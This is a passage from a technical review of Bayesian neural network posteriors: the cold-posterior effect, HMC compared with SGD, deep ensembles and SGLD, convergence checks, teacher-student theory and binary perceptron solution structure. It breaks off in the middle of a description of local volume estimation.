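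If a network with weights drawn from the prior had produced the labels, no temperature could beat T = 1 on average. The effect therefore suggests a fault in the sampler, the likelihood or the prior.

Two details of the comparison favoured SGD. The weight decay for the trained ResNet-20 corresponds to a prior variance of 0.01 or less, while the sampler's prior had a variance of 1. On the film reviews, SGD overfitted, so the team reported its best test accuracy over all passes through the data, in effect using the test set to choose when to stop training. Neither detail explains why cold samples did better than warm ones.

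### Looking for the fault

Wenzel and colleagues tested the sampler against HMC on networks with one to three hidden layers of ten units, using labels from a network with random weights. The two methods agreed closely, and both predicted best at T = 1. For ResNet-20, changing the batch size between 32 and 256 did not remove the effect, and they calculated that too few samples could not explain it either. These results make inaccurate sampling a less likely explanation, but the direct comparison with HMC covered only tiny networks.

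The prior looked more suspicious, because a ResNet-20 with weights drawn from it typically assigned nearly all the photographs to the same few classes. The effect remained at every prior variance they tried. In fully connected networks, it became stronger as they added layers or units.

In one experiment, they trained ResNet-20 with SGD until it converged, ran the sampler from there for 500 passes, and then switched back to SGD. The network recovered its original test accuracy, so SGD's good result did not depend on some special property of the initial weights that sampling destroyed. Peleg and Hein found something similar when they started SGD from networks found by guess and check.

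Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 turns a Gaussian prior of variance 1 into one of variance 0.01 and makes each training example count 100 times. *How good is the Bayes posterior in deep neural networks really?*, a set of reading notes with the same title as the paper, points out that with two classes the second change mostly shifts the likelihood curve for one example and hardly alters its shape. At T = 1, the likelihood reaches half its maximum when the two outputs are equal. At T = 0.01, it does so when the correct output leads by about 5, and the slope there is 0.35 instead of 0.25. A cold posterior therefore favours networks that fit every training example confidently, as well-trained networks do. The notes suggest that the change to the prior may matter more, and that giving the prior and the likelihood separate temperatures would have distinguished the two effects.

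### Sixty million passes through the data

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on the same two kinds of network. They removed the sampler's main approximations by computing every gradient on the full training set and keeping the accept-reject step. The computation took 512 TPU devices, Google's machine-learning chips.

They replaced batch normalisation in ResNet-20 with filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, so the likelihood is no longer a product over separate examples. They also used a smooth activation function because HMC then accepts more proposals. They trained every method on the same 40,960 images so that the data divided evenly among the chips.

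They chose the length of each HMC path from the width α of the prior. In a direction where the posterior is Gaussian with standard deviation α, the particle swings back and forth. After a time πα/2, a quarter of a full swing, its position depends only on its random starting momentum, not on its starting position. A weight that the data don't constrain therefore gets a value independent of its previous one at every iteration. Most weights in both networks turned out to have a posterior about as wide as the prior.

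For ResNet-20, the prior variance was 1/5 and the step size 0.00001, which gives 70,248 leapfrog steps per path. Each sample took about an hour. The team ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples from each and kept the next 240. In total, this took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for one SGD network. For the CNN-LSTM, each sample took 105 seconds, and the team kept 1,200 samples.

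### HMC, SGD and deep ensembles

Izmailov and colleagues used two measures of how closely other methods matched HMC. Agreement is the share of test images for which two methods' averaged predictions give the same label. Total variation, which also accounts for confidence, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities for each image. If one method gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, and another gives 90% and 10%, the total variation is 0.1.

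The table shows the results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined, so it indicates roughly how close a match we could expect. Mean-field variational inference fits a separate Gaussian to each weight.

| Method | Test accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
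| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |

HMC beat a single SGD network by 6.2 percentage points. The deep ensemble closed 5.1 points of that gap, so averaging accounts for about four-fifths of it. The remaining 1.2 points are a fairer measure of the difference between posterior sampling and gradient training. HMC also beat both SGD and deep ensembles on the film reviews. A single chain of 80 samples reached 86.6% there.

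Individual HMC samples, however, are worse than individual SGD solutions, according to Izmailov and colleagues, because at T = 1 the chain stays at a higher training loss than SGD reaches. The samples do better only when their predictions are averaged. For some test photographs, a chain's samples gave the correct label probabilities ranging from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Averaging partly cancels these confident mistakes, and a few hundred samples together are a good substitute for an ensemble of trained networks.

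HMC and the deep ensemble choose the same label on 91.5% of images, compared with the roughly 80% expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were unrelated. For agreement to be this high, the ensemble must misclassify at least about 60% of the images that HMC misclassifies. As with Mingard and colleagues' results, this may be partly because some images are hard for any network.

Ensembles and SGLD are about equally close to HMC, which is surprising because SGLD is designed to sample the posterior and ensembles are not. (Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble is closer in total variation on CIFAR-10, but their own figures, 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 for SGLD, slightly favour SGLD.) The team takes the result to mean that ensembles approximate the posterior well, but it could also mean that SGLD approximates it fairly poorly. SGLD uses the same minibatch gradients as SGD,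 and the team notes that on corrupted images it behaves more like an ensemble than like HMC.

As the majority votes in the two-weight classifier showed, agreement between averages also says little about how often each method finds a particular function.

The priors did not match exactly either, because Izmailov and colleagues tuned weight decay for SGD and prior variance for HMC separately. The two settings correspond to similar variances for ResNet-20 (1/10 and 1/5) but very different ones for the CNN-LSTM (1/3 and 1/40). The mismatch probably matters little for the ranking, because in shorter HMC runs every prior variance they tried gave better accuracy than SGD.

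### Corrupted images

The methods performed differently when Izmailov and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities.

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| One SGD network | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| SGLD | 78.8% | 78.0% |
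| SGLD with momentum and cyclical steps | 76.4% | 80.9% |

HMC fell six points behind the deep ensemble and did no better than one SGD network, and at high intensities it did worse. The team reproduced the problem with a small network trained on clean MNIST digits and tested on noisy ones. At one noise level, an SGD network was about 60% accurate and a single HMC sample about 20%. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 brought HMC level with SGD, but changing the width of the prior at T = 1 did not.

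This can happen, for example, when 100 pixels are black in every training image. The weights attached to them have no effect on the training loss, so in each posterior sample they are random draws from the prior, while in gradient training weight decay shrinks them towards zero. If the prior variance is 1/5, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to those pixels in a test image shifts a hidden unit's input by about √(100 × 0.2 × 0.25) = 2.2. At T = 0.001 the shift is 0.07. Narrowing the prior alone would also reduce the shift, but it would restrain the weights that the network needs, whereas cooling strengthens the influence of the data on those weights. The MNIST results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately from other possible causes.

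Posterior samples and trained networks could therefore match on every clean test image and still respond differently when an input changes in a direction in which the training images never vary. Anyone using samples to predict how trained networks behave on unusual inputs would need to check whether the two agree on those inputs.

### What causes the cold-posterior effect

In their HMC runs on the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and found the best accuracy at T = 1. They then looked for the reason why Wenzel and colleagues had found otherwise. On CIFAR-10, they traced it to data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the training images at every pass. Running Wenzel and colleagues' own code with and without augmentation gave these accuracies:

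| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response normalisation, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response normalisation, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with data augmentation, but without augmentation it lowered accuracy, whichever normalisation the network used. The best result in the table still comes from a cold posterior. With batch normalisation, augmentation raised accuracy by half a point at T = 1 and by six points at T = 0.1.

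The likely reason is that the standard likelihood counts an image once, however many versions of it the network receives. Flipping an image and shifting it by up to four pixels in each direction gives 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions. Together these carry more information than one example, though less than 162 independent ones, so the posterior at T = 1 is wider than it should be. Lowering the temperature is a crude correction for this. Wenzel and colleagues list two earlier projects that counted the data five or ten times for the same reason.

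Wenzel and colleagues also tested ResNet-20 with both augmentation and batch normalisation removed. They call the result slightly inconclusive but say that the effect remains. Izmailov and colleagues disagree, reading the same graph as showing nearly optimal performance at T = 1.

Augmentation can't explain the original result on film reviews, because the CNN-LSTM used none. The sampler's settings may explain it instead. Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and reached 85.5% at T = 1, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81%. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) reports a later test of the same kind of network on the same reviews, in which methods that approximate the posterior by a Gaussian predicted much better at low temperatures, while samplers similar to Wenzel and colleagues' showed only a very mild effect. A poor approximation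 to the posterior can therefore produce a cold-posterior effect that the posterior itself barely has.

Other evidence suggests that neither augmentation nor poor sampling fully explains the cold posterior effect. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites a study in which the effect persisted even after the researchers properly built augmentation into the likelihood. It also cites evidence that priors based on data reduce the effect in small models but increase it in large ones. In *Priors Matter* (2025), colder posteriors also clearly performed better in reinforcement learning, where an agent gathered its own data by playing simple video games. Those tests used 50 random seeds.

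*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives the most general account. It concludes that a wrong prior or likelihood causes the effect only if the T = 1 posterior underfits, meaning it doesn't follow the training data closely enough. This would fit the augmentation results, since counting each image only once makes the data term too weak. It would also fit the strong effect under priors that favour unsuitable functions.

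The same work shows that a cold posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different likelihood and prior. An example with two classes shows why both have to change. Suppose a network gives the classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 we square these numbers, which gives 0.64 and 0.04. They add up to 0.68 instead of 1, so we divide by 0.68 to get a proper likelihood. This factor depends on the weights, so it has to go into the prior. It would be 1 for a fully certain network and 0.5 for one that gives both classes the same probability. The new prior therefore favours weights that give confident answers on the training inputs, which is reasonable if people selected images whose labels are clear.

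In their 2026 summary of the dispute, Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood in classification, not to a flaw in the posterior. That seems a fair reading of the image experiments, but the reinforcement-learning result leaves the question open. T = 1 is therefore not automatically the right temperature for comparisons with trained networks. If SGD trains on augmented images, a T = 1 posterior that counts each image once is a poor match, and a difference between the two is weak evidence about the optimiser.

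### Did the chains sample the right distribution?

The conclusions above that treat HMC samples as the true posterior depend on the chains having mixed. One objection is that the chains move between regions without spending enough time in the largest ones, and so give too much weight to small regions that generalise badly. Izmailov and colleagues found R-hat below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. But R-hat was very large for some individual weights, and they accept that the chains don't mix perfectly in weight space.

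On ordinary test images, HMC generalised better than both SGD and the deep ensemble. Part of the argument rests on the opposite claim, that HMC generalised worse than SGD, which would be odd if Bayesian prediction is optimal. HMC did do worse on corrupted images, but Bayesian prediction is guaranteed to be optimal only on average over problems drawn from the prior, with test inputs from the same source as the training inputs. Even a perfect sampler could therefore do worse than SGD on corrupted images.

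Large R-hat values for some weights are also weaker evidence than they seem. As an earlier section explained, they can arise just because two chains sampled the same solutions with the hidden units in a different order. The low values for most weights don't show that the chains found all the important regions, because most weights follow the prior, and a chain can sample those correctly even if it misses some of the regions.

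Hopping freely between regions also shouldn't distort the proportions. If a chain with a working accept-reject step moves often between two regions, detailed balance ensures that it spends the right share of its time in each. The proportions go wrong when crossings are rare. A more plausible objection is that all three chains missed the same large region. Suppose a chain has a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering such a region at each iteration. The ResNet-20 chains made 870 iterations in all, so there is a 42% chance that none of them would have entered it. Their predictions could still have matched closely, like those of the stalled chains that Piccioli and colleagues observed.

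The published figures also suggest that the chains agreed less closely than the 91% implies. Izmailov and colleagues used a version of R-hat without the square root. With three chains, it reaches 1.1 when the standard deviation of the chains' means is 27% of the standard deviation within each chain, compared with the roughly 6% we would expect from 240 independent samples per chain. A prediction can therefore pass the test even if each chain provides only as much information as about 13 independent samples.

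Total variation gives a second check. Suppose that, on some image, half the samples put all their probability on one label and half put it all on another. If the samples were independent, the average prediction of one chain would differ from that of the other two combined by about 0.03. Most test images should be less uncertain than this, yet the mean difference between the chains was 0.074. Unless many images have their probability spread over several labels, either successive samples are strongly correlated or the chains weight some functions differently.

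This means that the HMC results only approximate the posterior, though they do so better than any earlier results. It doesn't show that the chains missed the solutions that generalise best. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that most of the posterior could in theory lie in regions that the chains never found. All three chains began from random weights, so a useful test would be to start more chains from networks trained with SGD and check whether they drift to the same predictions.

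Sommer and Rügamer similarly call R-hat on weights uninformative for neural networks, and they warn that checks on predictions can give good scores to chains that are misleadingly alike. A chain that finds a new kind of solution will differ from the others and raise R-hat, even though it makes the combined sample more representative. They consider finding a better test an open problem.

### Smaller networks and other data

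Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, compared HMC with 13 methods that need less computation, on networks of 2,651 to 20,501 parameters. The networks learned simple mathematical functions from noisy data. To compare the methods, Staber and Da Veiga used the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples that is zero only if they come from the same distribution. They calculated it once on the weights and once on the networks' predictions.

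Deep ensembles gave the best overall match to HMC on both measures. This supports Izmailov and colleagues' finding in a setting where HMC is much easier to run. But the match depended on the learning rate, and distance in weight space often rose as distance between predictions fell. The HMC reference was also fairly short, with three chains of 100 samples each after burn-in.

Their results also show that a method can predict well and still misrepresent the posterior. On one task, SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through, explained 99% of the variance in the test data. But its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 20% of the time, even at the best learning rate. A deep ensemble explained just as much of the variance and could reach 95% coverage. When the test inputs lay outside the range of the training data, the ensembles' intervals were also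 too narrow.

Radio astronomy provides a test on real data with few labels. Mohan and Scaife (2024), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification*, trained a convolutional network with 232,444 parameters on 584 images of galaxies. With augmentation, HMC had a test error of 4.2%, compared with 7.7% for ensembles of ten networks. The test set had only 104 galaxies, so the difference is fewer than four galaxies. Variational inference did slightly better than HMC, at 3.9%, despite approximating the posterior more crudely. But it needed a temperature of 0.01, with or without augmentation, while HMC showed no cold-posterior effect. This is further evidence that cooling can improve an approximation even when it does not improve the posterior itself.

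### The 2026 case for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling is now practical for networks with millions of parameters. They say that sampling from a good starting point takes about as long as the training that produced that point, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. In one small regression problem, matching the predictions from a single chain of 1,000 samples took an ensemble of 35 trained networks.

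They collect four larger comparisons, two from Sommer's work. The log score here is the average log probability a method assigns to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better.

| Network and task | Parameters sampled | Trained baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble: 90% accuracy, log score −0.30 | 91%, −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette photographs | 22 million | Deep ensemble: 77% accuracy, log score −0.99 | 77%, −0.77 |
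| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Averaged SGD weights: log score −0.56 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3 language model, detecting unfamiliar text | 218 million of 8 billion | SGD: detection score 0.80, loss on English 4.20 | 0.95, 4.40 |

Sampling improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy of the labels. Compared with deep ensembles, it raised accuracy by one point in one case and not at all in the other, but it improved the log score in both. For the language model, sampling was much better at recognising unfamiliar text but slightly worse at predicting English. These are good reasons to use sampling when reliable uncertainty matters. The main remaining computational burden is at prediction time, because every stored sample has to process each new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as a single network.

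The comparisons are less useful for deciding whether gradient descent and the posterior find the same functions. Sommer and Rügamer recommend starting chains from trained networks, but then, as described earlier, the optimiser may already have determined which regions the samples come from. They also accept that nobody can guarantee convergence with a realistic amount of compute, and they describe deep ensembles as valid approximations to the posterior only in special cases.

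## Teacher-student experiments, where the correct posterior can be calculated

In the teacher-student setting from the first section, one network labels the data for another. If the inputs are random and the teacher's weights come from the student's prior, statistical physics can predict the error of an ideal posterior sample. Researchers can then check a Markov chain and a trained network separately against that prediction. With a set of photographs, nobody knows the correct posterior, so when samples and trained networks disagree, it is hard to tell whether the optimiser or the sampler is responsible.

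In the simplest case, the teacher has d inputs and one hidden layer of k units. It labels an input x with

y = Σ v_i σ(w_i·x) + noise of variance Δ

Each w_i is a feature, meaning a vector of input weights of length 1, and v_i is its strength. The overlap q_i is the dot product of the teacher's feature i with the student's. It is 0 if the student has learned nothing about the feature and 1 if the student has copied it exactly. The Bayesian model average then has the error

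ε = Σ v_i² [g(1) − g(q_i)]

where g(q) is the average of σ(a)σ(b) for two standard Gaussian numbers a and b with correlation q. A single posterior sample has twice this error, as the first section showed. The theory that predicts the overlaps is not rigorous. It assumes large networks and treats the combined effect of many features as Gaussian noise, so researchers also test it with simulations.

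### Strong features first

Nguyen applied this theory to teachers whose features differ in strength, with v_i proportional to i^−β. For n training examples, the signal-to-noise ratio of feature i is

snr_i = n v_i² / [d(Δ + ε)]

The error ε appears here because the features that the student hasn't yet learned act as extra noise. The posterior contains information about feature i only if this ratio exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. For the cubic activation (z³ − 3z)/√6, g(q) is q³ and the threshold is about 1.46. As the ratio crosses this threshold, the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.65.

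As the amount of data grows, an ideal student therefore learns the features one after another, starting with the strongest. If β = 1, quadrupling the data roughly doubles the number of learned features and halves the error. Once the student has learned every feature, more data only makes its copies more accurate, and quadrupling the data cuts the error to a quarter.

### The student trained with Adam

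Nguyen then trained students with Adam on data from a teacher with 200 inputs, 100 hidden units and β = 1. With 40,000 examples, about two for each of the teacher's weights, a narrower student had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher. The wider student used its extra units to fit features that the data could not determine.

When the student's width was close to the number of learnable features, its error fell with more data at nearly the same rates as the ideal error, both while new features were still appearing and afterwards. But with the most data, Adam still missed roughly the weakest 5% of features, and its error fell more slowly than predicted. Nguyen's experiments don't show whether this is a basic computational limit or a result of the learning rate and other training settings.

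Adam's error can fall at the same rate as the posterior's even if the two learn different features from the same data. Nguyen conjectures that Adam follows the same rule as the ideal student but with a higher threshold. If the threshold were twice as high and β = 1, Adam would learn about 71% as many features as the ideal student from the same amount of data, but its error would fall at the same rate.

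The ideal error is also the error of an average over many posterior samples, while the Adam student is a single network. For a feature that the data cannot determine, each posterior sample contains a random guess, which contributes 2v_i²g(1) to the error. Averaging cancels these guesses and reduces the contribution to v_i²g(1). A narrow student that leaves the feature out gets the same reduction, so choosing the right width provides part of the benefit of averaging. The student with all 100 units, which has the same architecture as the posterior samples, did worse than the narrower one.

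Nguyen also found that training worked less well when the student's v_i were fixed at the teacher's correct values, and the student was more likely to get stuck in a local minimum. Correct information can't increase the expected error of an ideal Bayesian student, so this effect must come from the training process.

### Chains that start from the answer

HMC simulations agreed with the predicted overlaps and errors in every setting that Nguyen tested. But each chain started with the teacher's weights for the features that the theory predicted were learnable, and with random weights for the rest. The simulations therefore confirm that the predicted state is stable and has the predicted error, but they do not test how many features are learnable or whether a chain would reach this state from a random start. Nguyen notes that a random start can take exponentially long. The informed-start test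 of Piccioli and colleagues addresses this by running a second chain from an ordinary start.

The cubic activation shows why the starting point matters. Nguyen proposes a formula, described as an educated guess, for deciding which of several possible states dominates the posterior. When all the features are equally strong and the noise variance is 0.02, the formula predicts that the dominant overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.94 as n/(kd) passes about 1.11. However, an overlap of 0 remains a local optimum no matter how large n/(kd) becomes, so a chain that starts from random weights must cross a barrier to reach the typical posterior state. With two hidden layers, the student can't learn either layer without the other.

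Experiments with random starts found such traps. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, students trained with Adam stayed for a long time on a plateau in test error. In what the theory calls the universal solution, the student learns a quadratic approximation of the teacher without identifying its individual features. The error on the plateau was about twice the ideal error for this solution, which is about the error of a single sample from it. Students whose error fell below the plateau eventually came close to the specialised solution, in which the student's hidden units line up with the teacher's.

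With little data, the universal solution is the correct posterior state. Beyond a critical amount of data, the specialised solution becomes the correct one, but algorithms can still get stuck in the universal one. Adam and HMC both escaped it in a practical amount of time at the network sizes tested, but Barbier and colleagues argue that for many teachers the time needed grows exponentially with d. When the strengths v_i took only a few discrete values, Adam, two Monte Carlo samplers and a message-passing algorithm all failed to find the specialised solution.

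A sampler and an optimiser can therefore agree even when neither matches the posterior. On real data, where nobody could calculate the correct error, this agreement would look like evidence that gradient training samples the posterior.

### Finite networks and the infinite-width posterior

Many comparisons replace the posterior of a finite network with the NNGP, so it also helps to sample the finite posterior and see how the two differ. In *Beyond NNGP*, Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026) did this for a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. They trained it on six points of a function that steps from 0 to 1, and sampled its output at another point with MALA.

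The sampler ran with two scalings. Under the usual one, the output had a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 1.98. The other multiplied the log likelihood by the width and divided the network's output by √128, which gave a mean of 1.94 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

Most of this difference in spread comes from the scaling. The second version is equivalent to multiplying the training labels by √128, or 11.3, and dividing the sampled outputs by the same number. Under this change, a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel would keep the same mean, but its standard deviation would fall from 1.98 to 0.17, close to the measured 0.19. The means of 1.94 and 1.88 are too close to show much, since with a standard deviation of 1.98, reducing the standard error to the size of the gap would take about 1,200 independent samples.

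The better evidence is that the samples in the second version clustered where a theory of finite-width effects predicted. In this theory, the network's kernel can move away from the NNGP kernel if the improvement in fit outweighs the change's low prior probability. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that with labels scaled up in this way, the most probable kernel differs from the NNGP kernel unless all the labels are zero. With ordinary labels, the posterior of a wide enough network still approaches the NNGP posterior.

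Baglioni and colleagues sampled deeper networks, with up to about 10 hidden layers, using around 1,000 training examples from MNIST and other standard datasets. The MNIST networks had 200 units per layer. Their theory corrects the NNGP kernel for finite width, and it agreed well with the samples overall. For one hidden layer and one output, the correction multiplies the whole kernel by a number that depends on the data. When the network fits the labels exactly, this number cancels in the formula for the mean prediction, K(x,X)K(X,X)⁻¹y, and changes only the spread of the predictions. A comparison of averaged predictions could therefore miss a finite-width effect that changes the probabilities of individual functions.

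The difference is larger in the parity task described earlier, where a finite network learned features that the NNGP lacked. Göring and colleagues suggest that this learning reinforces itself. Hidden units that happen to line up with the relevant inputs receive larger updates. As they improve the fit, they leave less error for the other units to correct, and weight decay keeps those units' weights small. A simplified theory that left out this selection of inputs predicted when learning began, but greatly underestimated how much the test error then fell. The predictions matched the sampled networks once the theory let the prior variance of each input's weights adapt to the data.

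### One neuron with binary weights

The clearest theoretical case in which optimisers and the posterior find different solutions involves a single neuron. The symmetric binary perceptron has N weights, each equal to −1 or +1, and must satisfy αN random constraints. For each random Gaussian pattern ξ, it requires

|ξ·w| ≤ κ√N

The model has no teacher and so nothing to generalise to. It can be used to study only which solutions exist and which ones algorithms can find. With a uniform prior and the 0-1 likelihood, the posterior gives every solution the same probability.

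If κ = 1, a random choice of weights satisfies each constraint with probability 0.683, and solutions exist up to α = 1.82. For N = 1,000 and α = 0.5, about 10^218 weight settings are solutions, which is about one in 10^83.

Almost all of these solutions are isolated. Damien Barbier (2026) explains this in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, using the values of ξ·w/√N. (He is not the Jean Barbier of the teacher-student studies above.) In a typical solution, these values follow a Gaussian distribution cut off at −κ and κ, so many patterns lie very close to the limits. For example, if N = 10,000, α = 0.5 and κ = 1, flipping one weight changes each value by about 0.016 on average, which breaks about 28 of the 5,000 constraints. The chance of breaking none is about e^−28, so almost certainly none of the 10,000 possible flips leads to another solution.

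A plain Metropolis chain therefore can't move between typical solutions. Barbier notes that it can do so only when α is as small as about ln(N)/√N, which is 0.09 in this example. A flip then still breaks about five constraints on average, but roughly 50 of the 10,000 possible flips break none, so the chain can move. The binary-weight image networks in the Wang-Landau experiments had at most 0.008 training images per weight. That is low enough for the chain to move if these networks behave like a perceptron, though multilayer networks may not.

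### The rare solutions that algorithms find

*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015), by Baldassi, Zecchina and colleagues, explained why some simple learning rules can train a binary neuron. Physicists had shown that typical solutions were isolated, which suggested that training should be very hard. Their calculations gave every solution equal weight, so the most numerous kind determined the result. Baldassi and colleagues instead looked for solutions with many others nearby. They found extremely dense clusters that simple learning rules can reach but that are too rare to affect the equal-weight calculation.

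For example, suppose there are 10^200 isolated solutions and one cluster of 10^150 solutions. A posterior sample lies in the cluster with probability 10^−50, but a local search may end in the cluster almost every time because it can't find the isolated solutions. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extended the result from two possible values per weight to any limited number of discrete values.

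Baldassi, Zecchina and colleagues also found that solutions in the dense clusters generalise better than typical ones. This is consistent with the optimality of Bayesian prediction, which concerns predictions averaged over the posterior. A single solution can do better than a typical posterior sample without doing better than the averaged prediction.

Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, describe algorithms that search for such regions deliberately. Instead of the ordinary loss L, the algorithms approximately minimise

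L_LE(w) = −(1/b) log ∫ exp(−bL(w′) − bc|w′ − w|²/2) dw′

The constant b acts as an inverse temperature, and c determines how close w′ must be to w. This loss is low when there are many good solutions near w. One of the algorithms trains several copies of a network and repeatedly pulls them towards their average, so they can all do well only in a wide region of low loss. With an improved training schedule, these methods generalised better than ordinary SGD on standard image networks. The result shows that targeting such regions can help, but not that ordinary SGD finds solutions that are rare under the posterior.

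### Paths between solutions

A solution with others nearby may still be hard to reach, because a local algorithm also needs a route to it. Damien Barbier therefore counts chains of solutions in which each differs only slightly from the next, and calls the collection the connected ensemble. Solutions on these chains keep most patterns away from the limits at −κ and κ, so they can tolerate small changes. Those in the middle of a chain are more robust than those at its ends.

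An earlier study considered only "no-memory" paths, on which each solution depends directly only on its immediate neighbours. Barbier removed this restriction and found that connected solutions exist for harder problems too. The table gives the results for κ = 1.

| Constraints per weight, α | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Up to about ln(N)/√N | Even typical solutions are connected, and plain Monte Carlo works |
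| Up to 0.74 | Typical solutions are isolated, but local algorithms can reach no-memory paths |
| 0.74 to 0.98 | Only paths with longer memory remain accessible |
| 0.98 to 1.82 | Solutions exist, but they are isolated |
| Above 1.82 | No solutions exist |

The evidence is stronger for α below 0.74, where the earlier study used a modified Monte Carlo algorithm to find no-memory solutions. For α between 0.74 and 0.98, Barbier calculates, using approximations, that paths exist and infers that local algorithms can follow them.

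### What is provably hard

Part of the difference between search and sampling has been proved. In *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron*, El Alaoui and Gamarnik (2024) showed that no stable algorithm, meaning one whose output changes little when the patterns change slightly, can sample the solutions even approximately uniformly at any fixed α above zero. Since efficient algorithms can find solutions when α is small enough, El Alaoui and Gamarnik suggest that the solutions these algorithms find must be highly atypical.

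The evidence about individual solutions is weaker. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves that a stable algorithm finds a strongly isolated solution with probability at most about 0.84. Nearly all solutions are strongly isolated, so a uniform sampler would find one almost every time. But under this bound, a stable algorithm could also find one in most of its runs.

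Finding even one solution becomes hard when the constraints are tight enough. *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022) proves that for small κ, stable algorithms fail once α exceeds a constant times κ² log(1/κ). Known algorithms work up to about κ². At κ = 0.1, solutions exist up to α = 0.27 but κ² is only 0.01, so for most of this range there may be no trained network to compare with the posterior.

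### An atypical optimiser or a stuck sampler

Trained networks and samples can differ for two reasons. The optimiser may tend to find solutions that are rare under the posterior, as in the binary perceptron. Or the chain may not have converged to the posterior, as when the Monte Carlo samplers of Barbier and colleagues failed to find the specialised solution.

The test suggested earlier for real data, with one chain started from a trained network and another from random weights, can sometimes distinguish these possible causes. If both chains settle on the same distribution of functions, and the trained network's function is very rare in that distribution, the optimiser is probably the cause.

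This test would fail in the binary perceptron. A Metropolis chain started in a dense cluster would probably stay there, because it could not cross to the isolated solutions. The trained solution would then look typical even if its cluster held only 10^−50 of the posterior probability. A chain started from random weights would probably not find an isolated solution either. We know that the cluster is rare only because theorists can calculate how many solutions of each kind exist.

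The problem is probably less severe in ordinary networks than in the perceptron, where every binary solution has the same posterior probability, however many other solutions are near it. With real-valued weights, a wide region of low loss has more volume than a narrow one, so it gets more posterior probability. Narrow regions may still dominate in total, though, because there may be far more of them. Pittorino and colleagues describe one-hidden-layer classifiers that have rare flat minima alongside narrower ones.

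## Estimating the volume around a single trained network

Sampling a whole posterior becomes impractical as networks grow, and even the long HMC chains for ResNet-20 may have missed important regions. For larger models, some researchers therefore start from one trained network and measure how much its weights can change before its behaviour changes.

Staying local also has a theoretical justification. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual convergence guarantees for stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow. They prove that a network with two or more linear layers violates this assumption. For example, suppose the loss is w⁴ and the step size is such that a Langevin step without noise takes w to w(1 − 0.02w²). A chain at w = 20 would then jump to −140 and next to 54,740. If the chain runs forever, the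 noise will eventually carry it as far out as w = 20, but a short run that starts near the minimum will almost never get there.

A local measurement estimates the prior probability of one region, but not P(S), the total prior probability of all weights that fit the training data. We can use local measurements to compare two trained networks, because P(S) cancels in the ratio, but not to find what share of all solutions either network represents.

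### Measuring a neighbourhood

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose define a neighbourhood around the trained network by how much the outputs change. They measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities. For two classes, changing a prediction from 90% to 85% gives a divergence of about 0.011. The neighbourhood contains every setting of the weights that we can reach in a straight line from the trained weights without the average divergence exceeding a cutoff, usually 0.01.

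All the weight vectors in the neighbourhood of the trained network compute nearly the same function f, so the neighbourhood's volume is related to the prior probability P(f). But this volume leaves out distant weight vectors that compute the same function, such as those with the hidden units in a different order.

Ordinary volume can be infinite here, because weights attached to pixels that are always black can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use the distribution of starting weights instead. Their "local volume" is the probability that a random initialisation lands in the neighbourhood. They estimate it as follows:

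1. Draw a random direction u in weight space.
2. Move away from the trained weights along u, and use a binary search to find the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the cutoff.
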